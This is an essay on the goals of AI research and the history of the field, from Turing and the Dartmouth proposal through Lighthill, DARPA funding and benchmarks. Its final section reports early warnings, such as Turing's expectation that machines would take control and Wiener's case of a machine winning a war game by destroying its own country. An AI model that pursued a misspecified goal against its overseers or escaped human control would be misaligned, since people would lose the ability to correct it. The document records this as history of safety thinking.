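# The goals of AI research: science, innovation, human benefit and safety

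## What goals does AI research have?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that studies intelligence and tries to build machines that have some of it, such as programs that play chess, diagnose infections or hold a conversation. Serious work began soon after the Second World War, and the field has had its name since 1956. Its researchers have always had different goals. Some want to know how thinking works, some want a machine that can do what a person does, by whatever means, and others want a product that people will use. Most have assumed that people would be better off as a result, and preventing serious harm from AI became a research subject of its own only much later.

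These aims require different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because one machine can serve several of them and one grant proposal can list them all. When a program wins at chess, researchers still need to do further work to learn whether it explains anything about human chess players or benefits anyone.

### Shneiderman's two goals

In a 2020 article, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reduced the goals of AI research to two, emulation and application. He renamed them science and innovation in his 2022 book on human-centered AI. In the chapter *Science and Innovation Goals* (2022), he defines the science goal as understanding computational agents, and also how people perceive, think and move, "so as to build computers" that can match or beat people at tasks. The innovation goal, which he says some would call the engineering goal, is to develop widely used products and services.

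Shneiderman cautions that most researchers fall somewhere between the two. His book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) draws four design conflicts from the contrast, such as whether to build a humanlike robot or an appliance. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, found that Shneiderman tries to portray both sides fairly but strongly favours innovation, by which he means tools that let people work far better, not machines that replace them. His definition of the innovation goal reflects this preference, since it says the products come from "applying HCAI methods", where HCAI is the human-centered AI he recommends. Many widely used AI products were developed without that approach, so a more neutral definition of the innovation goal is the aim of turning AI methods into widely used products and services.

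The definition of the science goal needs more revision, because the words "so as to" join two aims when one can be achieved without the other. The first is to understand intelligence, natural or artificial, and the term "science goal" is best kept for that alone. (It doesn't cover the use of AI to make discoveries in biology or physics, usually called AI for science.) The second, here called the replication aim, is to build machines that perform tasks as well as or better than humans, whether or not this explains anything.

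People have tried to explain intelligence and to build capable programs, sometimes pursuing one goal without much of the other. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with J. C. Shaw, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. They cared less about whether it got correct answers than about how its reasoning steps compared with those of human subjects on the same problems, which tested the program as an explanation of human reasoning. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described the opposite case in an introduction for lay readers. McCarthy (2007) argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers don't understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. That may be too harsh as a general rule, since an inefficient program can still rest on a sound theory, but it does mean that a high score isn't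 an explanation by itself.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in the *Introduction* to their standard AI textbook that early writers often confused two claims, arguing that a program did well on a task and was therefore a good model of human performance, or the reverse. They say that later separating these claims let both AI and cognitive science, which studies minds through experiments and computer models, develop faster.

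### Other ways of dividing the field

This separation already appeared in the field's own lists of its aims. Eighteen researchers met in June 1996 to survey the state of AI. The resulting report, *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* by Doyle, Dean and colleagues, lists four aims. One is to build intelligent machines, "whether or not these operate in the same way as people do". Another is to use computational models to understand the psychology and behaviour of people, animals and artificial agents. The other two are to formalize knowledge and mechanize reasoning, and to make working with a computer as easy and helpful as working with a skilled, cooperative person.

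The philosopher Aaron Sloman puts more emphasis on understanding. *Goals of AI* lists three goals: studying and modelling existing intelligent systems, mainly human beings; exploring possible intelligent systems in theory; and using both kinds of work to solve practical problems. Researchers can pursue the second goal without studying people, because a theory of how any system could plan or see would be a theory of intelligence even if no animal worked that way. The practical problems go beyond building products and include people's difficulties with learning and emotion.

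He objects to colleagues who treat AI as a branch of engineering concerned only with designing useful machines. This leaves out much of what the field does, and he thinks it also makes for bad engineering, like trying to build an aeroplane without knowing aerodynamics. His claim about bad engineering concerns how the goals depend on each other, so it isn't true by definition and could be false.

McCarthy defines AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". He considers using computers to understand human intelligence a related task, and says most AI work studies the problems that the world presents to intelligence rather than studying people or animals. The ultimate aim, he says, is to write programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as humans, though many researchers are much less ambitious. This aim is now usually called artificial general intelligence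 (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. Sloman and McCarthy would both accept the word "science", but Sloman starts from the minds that exist, while McCarthy starts from the machines he would like to have.

Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI by what counts as success. They ask whether a definition concerns thought or behaviour, and whether the standard is likeness to humans or an ideal they call rationality, which means doing the right thing given what the system knows. Two questions with two answers each give four approaches:

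- Thinking humanly: the program should reason as people do, so its author needs evidence about how people reason. Newell and Simon's program belongs here.
- Acting humanly: the program should pass for a person. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator puts written questions and tries to tell from the answers whether a person or a computer wrote them.
- Thinking rationally: the program should draw correct conclusions by the rules of logic.
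- Acting rationally: the program should act so as to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it is uncertain.

Russell and Norvig organise their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around the goal of building agents that act rationally. They argue that correct inference is only one way of acting well, and that the rational standard is general and mathematically well defined, whereas human behaviour suits one particular environment. They also see little value in imitating humans, and note that aeronautical engineers don't aim to make "machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons".

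The replication aim doesn't exactly fit any of the four approaches. It requires a machine to reach human performance but not to resemble a human. A machine that multiplies faster than any person meets the aim for multiplication, but would immediately be recognizable as a machine in Turing's test. All four approaches also set a standard only for the machine. A system could act rationally by Russell and Norvig's definition while pursuing a goal that is bad for everyone else.

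### Benefit, safety and the place of a goal in a project

The human-benefit goal is to make people's lives better, and the evidence for it is what happens to people. Adoption and revenue are evidence about innovation. One of McCarthy's examples is a program that advises whether to accept a credit card purchase. Even if every bank bought it, whether cardholders were better off would depend on how much fraud it stopped, how many honest customers it turned away, and who got the savings.

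The safety goal is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It is distinct from the goal of human benefit, even though harm makes lives worse, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. MYCIN, a program of 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. McCarthy writes that it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users observed its limitations. Those limitations were severe, because MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, doctors, death or events in time. A careful doctor could have benefited from it, but it would not have protected a careless one from mistakes, since a program without a concept of death can't warn that a patient is dying. A program that answered every case with advice to ask a doctor would be much safer than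 MYCIN, but it would not help anyone.

Benefit and safety also tend to enter a project at a different point from the other goals. A team has something it is trying to find or build, a reason for doing so, and limits it accepts along the way. For example, a group might build a program that finds tumours in scans because early treatment saves lives, on condition that a radiologist confirms each finding. Benefit most often appears as a reason, and even a sincere reason may not affect the work. If the group measures only how many tumours the program finds, it won't learn whether patients live longer.

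Safety most often appears as a limit, but researchers can also make human benefit or safety the direct aim of their work. For example, they can run a trial of patient survival or design a method that keeps a system under human control. Russell and Norvig's textbook came to include safety in its description of what the field builds. The third edition describes a field that tries to understand and build intelligent entities. A later edition, as quoted in Alex's reading notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, describes machines that can compute how to act "effectively and safely".

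### Understanding and use together

Shneiderman places his two goals at the ends of a line when he says that most researchers fall in between. The political scientist Donald Stokes thought a line misrepresented research in general. He was criticizing Vannevar Bush, who led American science during the Second World War and whose 1945 report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, shaped how the United States funded research afterwards. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that applied research drives out basic research when the two mix. His view led to the familiar spectrum from basic to applied research.

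Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends of the spectrum between basic and applied research. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes recounts that Pasteur wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level in order to deal with anthrax in sheep, cholera in chickens, spoiled milk and wine, and rabies in people. Placing him in the middle would suggest that he cared only moderately about understanding and use. Stokes therefore folded the line at its midpoint to make a plane, with one axis for the degree to which research seeks understanding and the other for the degree to which it considers use. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom is high only on understanding. Thomas Edison is high only on use. He once recorded an effect in a heated filament that might have led him to the electron, but he went on with the lighting business. Pasteur is high on both, and Stokes called such work use-inspired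 basic research.

Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, shows that Stokes did not rank Pasteur's corner above the others, although many who cite him think he did. Stokes thought that research of any kind could lead to research of any other kind, and he wanted to refute the belief that knowledge flows only from basic to applied research. Klahr also describes what Stokes wrote about the corner he left unnamed, where research seeks neither general explanation nor use. Stokes placed investigators' curiosity about particular things there, and his example was the patient recording of bird markings for a field guide.

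Stokes's two axes describe AI research better than a single line does, because a researcher can move toward products without moving away from understanding. But his "use" axis doesn't distinguish products that help people from those that merely sell, and neither axis measures harm.

### Deep Blue, goal by goal

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. It had 480 custom chess chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*) and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its main method was to search many steps ahead through possible moves and replies, score the resulting positions with a formula for which side stood better, and choose the move that left it best off against the opponent's best replies. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines of play that could not change the choice.

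Shneiderman reports that Deep Blue's builder, Feng-hsiung Hsu, believed the machine did not use AI methods. IBM said the same at the time in a list of frequently asked questions on its website. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, written before the rematch, called IBM's answer inaccurate. He observed that IBM seemed to equate AI with simulating human thought, but that AI researchers had developed the kind of search Deep Blue used in the 1950s, largely to deal with problems such as chess. If any technique deserved to be called AI, he argued, this one did. Korf is surely right about the history, but Hsu's view is still informative about the science goal, because it shows how little he claimed to have explained. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, he says that a deep enough search looks like intelligence at first glance, although "you're doing things very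 stupidly".

| Goal | Did Deep Blue meet it? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Barely, for human thought | McCarthy: chess programs substitute computation for understanding |
| Replication | Yes, for one task | It beat the world champion under tournament time controls |
| Innovation | Not directly | IBM retired the machine after the match |
| Human benefit | Not shown | Claims of later uses, without measured outcomes for people |
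| Safety | Hardly tested | A machine that only chooses chess moves has little power to harm |

The entries on innovation and benefit depend on how far one trusts IBM. According to its corporate history, *Deep Blue*, the machine's design was later used in financial modelling, data mining and drug development, and the work led to better training tools for chess players. That is possible, but the history gives no figures separating Deep Blue's contribution from that of faster computers generally. The entry on science can be disputed in Deep Blue's favour. If the science goal covers possible minds as well as actual ones, as Sloman proposed, then Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess at champion level without thinking as a champion does. McCarthy, who had hoped that chess would serve AI as the fruit fly served genetics, complained that competition and commerce had taken over, as if geneticists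 had spent their time breeding fruit flies to win races.

The people involved in Deep Blue had different reasons for building it. *Deep Blue System Overview*, by Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, described creating a world-championship chess computer as one of the oldest grand challenges in computer science. Korf thought that IBM saw the matches as marketing. Hsu recalled that when he designed an earlier machine in the same line, one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a chess computer ran about a thousand times faster. That goal belongs in the unnamed quadrant of Stokes's plane, alongside the example of bird markings, because it involved neither a search for general principles nor a plan for a product.

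## What did AI's founders and early funders want?

The people who started the field had mixed motives too, although they wrote little about products. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and soon put it aside. Anyone who tried to settle it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would end up running something like a Gallup poll, he wrote, and he thought that absurd. He substituted the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, and so turned a question about the nature of thought into one about performance. Towards the end of the paper he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, which is the replication aim in an early and very broad form. (He and the mathematician Norbert Wiener also gave early warnings about where this might lead.)

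Five years later, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer's work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten people work for two months. It started from the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe learning and every other feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If the conjecture is true, engineers could use a complete enough science of intelligence to build an intelligent machine. But the conjecture leaves open whether they need that science to build one, and several of the field's later arguments about itself come from that question.

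The four listed seven problems:

- getting more out of existing computers, because they thought that people's inability to program them was a bigger obstacle than the machines' capacity
- programming a computer to use language
- arranging idealized neurons so that they form concepts
- measuring how much work a calculation takes
- machines that improve themselves
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data
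- the part that randomness plays in creative thought

These are all research questions, and none involves a user or customer. In their individual statements, the proposers described different goals. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to build a series of brain models for gradually more complex environments, starting with very simple ones. Marvin Minsky wanted a machine that would form an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. McCarthy planned to study the relation of language to intelligence. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wanted a machine to show originality. He thought he could either find out how the brain does it and copy that, or take a class of problems that need originality and write a program to solve them. He had mostly tried the first approach and planned to try the second next. His topic stayed the same, but he was moving from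 the science goal towards the replication aim.

According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field's funding, the foundation's officers were sceptical at first. They granted $7,500 of the $13,500 the four had requested.

### Helping people or replacing them

Around 1960 some researchers began to argue for machines that would work with people. In a 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis", a close partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote a report on augmenting human intellect, by which he meant raising people's ability to understand and solve complex problems through better methods and training as well as better machines. A system can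 meet this aim by helping a person do a job better, without being able to do the job alone as the replication aim requires.

Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "replacing versus helping humans" among many disputes that had divided researchers. He had been in the field from the start and warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history. He thought the question was fundamentally ethical, but says that researchers treated it as a personal preference and declared their side in the prefaces of their papers. Those inclined to AI mostly ignored it. Researchers did not strictly have to choose, since they could see AI as the exploration needed for symbiosis between humans and computers. But interactive programs such as Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's drawing system, soon made cooperation between people and computers as technically exciting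 as intelligent machines, and many who chose to work on it never became part of AI. A survey of AI researchers' aims in 1970 would therefore have undercounted the aim of helping humans, because many of the people who held it were by then in a neighbouring field.

### Science, engineering or applied mathematics

Researchers who stayed in the field disagreed about what kind of discipline it was. Nils Nilsson, who worked at SRI, argued in his 1971 textbook that AI was, or soon would be, an engineering discipline, because its main goal was to build things. Newell and Simon argued in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that it was a science, and called the programmed machine "the organism we study". Although people design programs, they can't foresee everything a complex program will do, so they learn something by running it. Newell and Simon therefore regarded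 each new program as an experiment. They thought these experiments had so far shown that intelligent behaviour comes from manipulating symbols and searching selectively through possible solutions, the two ideas in the lecture's subtitle, "Symbols and Search".

Whether AI was engineering or the study of human thinking affected how its early theorem provers were judged. In 1956 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic by using rules of thumb. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that did much better, and argued that good theorem provers should be built on results from mathematical logic. As engineering, Wang's approach was the better one. Newell recalls that the AI community defended itself by stressing that it wanted to find out how humans would solve such problems. That is a good defence for researchers who studied humans, but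 by Newell's account most of those who simulated human thinking relied on casual observation and introspection, and only a few looked at experimental data.

Newell still thought AI had a better claim to be a science than the rest of computer science did, because its aim of understanding mind and intelligent behaviour came from outside computing and was shared by several other disciplines. He also saw that the choice affected how people spent their time. In computer vision, for example, researchers could study the environment to learn what the light reaching an eye reveals about it, or build a vision system and analyse the data it produced.

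Nilsson (1982) gave a third answer in *Artificial Intelligence: Engineering, Science or Slogan?*, which compared AI to applied mathematics. He thought AI was mainly about languages for representing knowledge and techniques for manipulating what they represent. People in other subjects could use these as they use equations, and AI researchers would usually care more about the form of the knowledge than its content. He made exceptions for common sense, because no other specialty claims it, and for knowledge about knowledge. He argued for leaving low-level vision and muscle control out of AI because they seemed to depend on a different technology.

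Definitions like his affected who counted as an AI researcher. Research on pattern recognition, such as recognizing characters or spoken words, used statistics and networks of simple units more than symbols. Newell thought that "by almost any account" pattern recognition and AI should have been a single field. In 1971 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

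### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, the question of what AI was became tied to grants. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he had no background in AI. He spent two months on the task. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history of the episode, reports from Lighthill's papers that he worked 39 whole days at £12.60 a day.

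Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted research by its long-term motive:

- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace human beings by machines for specific purposes. His examples range from recognizing printed characters and translating languages to proving theorems and working out the structure of chemicals.
- Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, aims to explain how brains and minds work. Researchers build models of, say, visual memory and compare them with data from biology or psychology.
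- Category B, which stands both for "bridge" and for "building robots", covers devices that mimic human functions without doing a useful job. A "robot" in this sense might be no more than a program that plays chess or stacks imaginary blocks.

He did not object to the aims of A or C, though he thought both had achieved less than people had hoped. But he saw little connection between them. If AI consisted only of these two, he argued, there would be no reason for them to share departments or a budget, since automation belongs with control engineering and brain models with biology. The case for a single field called AI therefore depended on B, which had to be justified by what it contributed to A and C.

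Lighthill judged that it had failed to do so, and most of his evidence concerned generality. Researchers at several centres had tried to build machines with a camera and an arm, and he found their reports "all disenchanting". The machines needed large amounts of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart against a plain background. Programs for general problem solving performed poorly on actual problems. Programs did well, in chess or elsewhere, only after programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular task.

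Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If each position in a game allows *b* moves, looking *d* moves ahead produces *b^d* lines of play. With 30 moves to choose from, six moves ahead gives 729 million lines and eight moves ahead gives about 656 billion, so a computer would have to be 900 times faster to search two moves further in the same time. He thought the same growth would defeat any general program that had to combine items from a large store of knowledge.

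Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written for a doctorate at MIT, could discuss a table-top of coloured blocks in ordinary English and carry out instructions to move them. Lighthill added a postscript about it because it had given new hope to some researchers who would otherwise have agreed with him. He admired the thesis but said it contributed mainly to the psychology of language, which is category C. He expected the combinatorial explosion to stop anyone who tried the same methods on a much wider subject. He predicted that AI would gradually split up over the next 25 years and that its successful parts would join the fields where people used them.

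Agar argues that all this rested on a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. *Brain boxes* (2025), a Royal Society blog post that draws on his paper, calls it "quite a strong steer". Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his three categories, directly or indirectly, from Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. In a 1965 report, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, studies of the nervous system at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

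### Did the categories leave out a science?

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that the scheme had no place for what he thought was the main subject, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and living things. He argued that such a subject exists because people, animals and machines all face a world of objects that move and actions whose effects they only partly know. He also claimed that how one solves a problem depends more on the kind of problem than on the solver, so that chess seems to need look-ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors".

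McCarthy is right about the definitions. A general study of problem solving that neither did a useful job nor modelled the brain could only go into category B, and Lighthill counted B as worthwhile only for what it gave to A and C. Such a study could have fully achieved its own aim and still not counted as a success. (Licklider and Engelbart had no obvious place either, since the stated aim of category A was to replace people.) Lighthill's own argument also depended on the subject his categories left out. The combinatorial explosion limits anything that searches through combinations, not just factory machines or models of nerve cells, and the finding that detailed knowledge helps to contain it is the sort of result that McCarthy's science would produce.

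It is less clear whether such a science would ever amount to much, and chess is evidence against McCarthy's view. He expected that master-level play would require programs to recognize patterns and "chess ideas", not just to search better. But Newell reports that highly successful chess programs appeared by 1975 that relied on good engineering and on searching a million positions per move, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion using the same methods on a much larger scale. Human masters examine far fewer positions. Two solvers can therefore handle the same problem in very different ways, which is roughly what Lighthill meant when he warned that words such as "learning" and "pattern recognition" exaggerated the overlap between automation and brain research.

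Expert systems, which applied an expert's knowledge to a narrow task, are better evidence for McCarthy's view. One of them was MYCIN, the program for diagnosing blood infections. Its builders kept the medical rules separate from the part that reasoned with them. Removing those rules left a general reasoning program, EMYCIN (for "Empty MYCIN"), that people could fill with rules about other subjects. EMYCIN automates no particular job and models no brain, so it fits neither A nor C. Lighthill could have replied that it came out of a project with a practical purpose, as he would have predicted.

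McCarthy himself called AI research "only moderately successful". He thought it had contributed significantly to practical applications, but mostly through things peripheral to AI's central ideas, such as the programming language LISP, which people outside AI had also found useful. He said much of the work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact, often without a coherent account of how the program works. The category Lighthill had left out was reasonable, but by McCarthy's own account AI researchers hadn't yet contributed much to it.

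Other critics of Lighthill wanted less from AI than McCarthy did. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed that AI's main justification was what it could reveal about human thought. He complained only that Lighthill seemed more interested in the brain's hardware than in its software.

### What happened in Britain

Lighthill's report made no costed recommendations, and he removed his specific comments on British work before the council published it in 1973, together with several replies. Writers on the history of AI have often blamed him for a dramatic slowdown in the research, now called the first AI winter, but the decisions belonged to the council and the universities. At Edinburgh, Michie's group had already made enemies, partly because it did so much research and so little teaching while other departments had heavy teaching loads.

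Lighthill never accepted the blame. In a 1982 letter, which Agar quotes, he maintained that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was answering a new review for the council by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, which recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had said in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, so his recommendation suggests that at least one sympathetic reader had come to think British AI needed more support, though it doesn't show how much of the shortfall Lighthill had caused.

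### Defence money and the turn to applications

American AI had a much larger patron, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1962 ARPA set up an office for computing research, with Licklider in charge. He had argued for partnership between people and computers, and he now funded research on intelligent machines as well. He justified the spending by saying that AI was a key to better military command and control systems.

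In practice he and his successors asked for little in return. According to the National Academies, one large computing project at MIT spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For the first 10 or 15 years, researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could work without immediate applications in mind. The funder's aim differed from the researchers', but this caused no problems as long as nobody asked for results.

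That changed from 1969, when a new director, Lawrence Roberts, turned AI into a formal programme with its own budget line, which brought requests for interim reports and tangible results. In the same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with "direct and apparent" use for specific military functions. Lighthill's report then led the department to appoint its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission. This hurt SRI, which had built a mobile robot named Shakey, even though SRI's work on planning and vision proved lasting.

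Meanwhile, some younger researchers were turning to practical problems on their own initiative. The early expert system DENDRAL began in 1965 as an attempt to mechanize scientific reasoning, with organic chemistry as the test case. It eventually rivaled expert chemists at working out the structure of certain kinds of molecule, and both Lighthill and McCarthy cited it with approval. By the 1980s, companies were buying expert systems to preserve the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs. Many companies reported good returns, but others found that a small change in practice could make a program obsolete.

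Governments added to the boom. In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would draw logical inferences at high speed. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, lists an American industrial research consortium, Britain's Alvey Programme and the European ESPRIT programme among its effects. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program, committing $1 billion over ten years. The program aimed to build three products: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60 percent of the money went to industry.

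At first, federal spending on basic AI research still grew, roughly doubling from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988. Spending on applied research grew faster, from $61.5 million to $188 million, and its share of the total rose from 58 to 69 percent, though the line between basic and applied depends partly on how officials label a budget. The contractors then had trouble meeting the programme's milestones, and the companies that made special computers for running LISP failed as cheaper general-purpose workstations improved. Funders lost some of their enthusiasm for AI and directed more of their high-performance computing work to problems such as weather prediction.

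### How a score became the measure of progress

DARPA learned from speech recognition research that a funder who wants results has to be able to recognize them. In 1971 Roberts asked for a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited set of speakers and a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody could be certain because the programme had started without a full plan for testing. Some of DARPA's managers decided that it had failed, and the agency cancelled the follow-on programme.

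When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the methods of evaluation in advance. The National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) helped to run a test every year. Researchers now call a test of this general kind a benchmark, and in its full form it works like this:

1. The organisers give every team the same recordings, with correct transcripts. Previously a team might have got a better result just because its speakers were clearer.
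2. They fix the metric beforehand. In speech recognition it is usually the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of words the program gets wrong, *D* the number it misses, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number the speaker actually said. One error of each kind in a 20-word sentence gives 3/20, or 15 percent.
3. They hold back a separate set of recordings until the test. A program could get a perfect score on the shared recordings by memorizing the transcripts, and even an honest team will gradually adjust its program to the examples it has. A hidden test set shows whether the program can deal with speech that its authors have never heard.
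4. They score all the entries in the same way and let everyone see the results, so that teams can copy whatever worked best and try again.

This arrangement dealt with the quarrel over HARPY. It also let funding officials see which approach was improving without understanding any of them, or needing someone like Lighthill to spend two months reading. Companies and university groups from several countries joined in. The National Academies found that participants quickly adopted the most successful techniques and moved them into products, but that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches. Critics connected this with DARPA's declining interest in basic research.

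Speech recognition also showed that a high-scoring method could come from anywhere. Most groups in the 1970s tried to build in the rules of English and some information about what the speaker might be trying to say. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker relied on probabilities instead, such as how often one word follows another. They used hidden Markov models, which treat recorded sounds as evidence of a sequence of unobserved states. Their approach soon did better than its competitors, and they later founded the company Dragon Systems to sell it. Many of the ideas behind such systems came from statisticians and electrical engineers, including people in the pattern-recognition research that AI's main conference had turned away in 1971.

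McCarthy complained in his review that a newsletter printed the scores of computer chess tournaments as if the programs were human players whose inner workings nobody could examine. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move. A benchmark makes the scores much more trustworthy, but a team can get the best score without explaining its program's mistakes.

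## When did human benefit and safety become research goals?

People warned that AI might be dangerous before the field had a name, but for about fifty years very few researchers worked on the danger. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, but he did not ask researchers to do anything about this. He expected intellectuals to oppose the work for fear of losing their jobs, and thought they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

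Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued on technical grounds that a machine can produce things its makers didn't put into it, though many people took comfort in believing otherwise. His example, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), was checkers-playing programs. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, they could beat the person who had programmed them, because they had changed the weight they gave to different features of a position. The programmer had chosen the features but no longer knew what strategy the machine was following.

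Wiener thought this became dangerous when a machine also worked too fast for people to follow. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may make so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has an off switch, but he doesn't know when to use it. Wiener expected a similar problem with a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules even if that meant destroying the country.

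Norbert Wiener asked designers to check that they had given a machine the purpose they really wanted and "not merely a colorful imitation of it", and said that human understanding of machines should develop as fast as their performance. He also told scientists not to assume that putting new powers to use faster is always better. These demands were sensible, but he didn't say how anyone could check a purpose before starting the machine, and few people in AI tried to solve that problem.

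The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking codes during the war, believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1965 essay, he defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than itself, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) finds the idea in a 1959 paper by Good. Good thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

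Good's proviso leaves the whole problem of safety to the machine. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends its quotation just before the proviso, and Good himself omitted it when he restated the claim elsewhere in his essay.

### Work that researchers should refuse

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked his colleagues to give up certain projects. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers shouldn't provide therapy, however well they performed, because it requires respect and understanding between people. He also objected to any project with irreversible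 side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless it met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. One example was speech recognition, which DARPA had been funding. He feared that governments would use it to listen to conversations on a large scale.

Weizenbaum's objection concerns human benefit more than safety, since it applies even if the machine works perfectly. McCarthy reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and complained that such vehement and vague moralizing invites abuse by people in authority. Speech recognition gives each of them some support, since it has made surveillance cheaper but also lets people write who can't use their hands. Nobody could have weighed these effects in 1976, so a researcher who tried to follow Weizenbaum's rule would often not have known what it required.

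*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the history of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. The group opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a planned automatic defence against Soviet missiles, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, with its military uses of AI. The US government announced both programmes in 1983.

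CPSR's members debated whether to argue that this work was wrong or that it would fail. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of the technology. In 1984 he, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations. They concluded that nobody should use AI systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences. David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel for Star Wars in 1985 because he thought the program's goals were unattainable. In his resignation letter he also described panel members dazzled by the money and speakers who couldn't hide their delight at an endless supply of technical challenges.

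CPSR asked researchers to turn down money, and some members lost work because of their stand. Many other computer scientists, including some at the same Xerox laboratory, supported Strategic Computing because they thought it could change their field's research for generations. CPSR argued mainly that the software would be unreliable, an objection that better software could answer. A moral objection to automatic weapons would not have had this weakness. After the Cold War, the reliability argument persuaded fewer people, and the group turned increasingly to privacy and free speech online.

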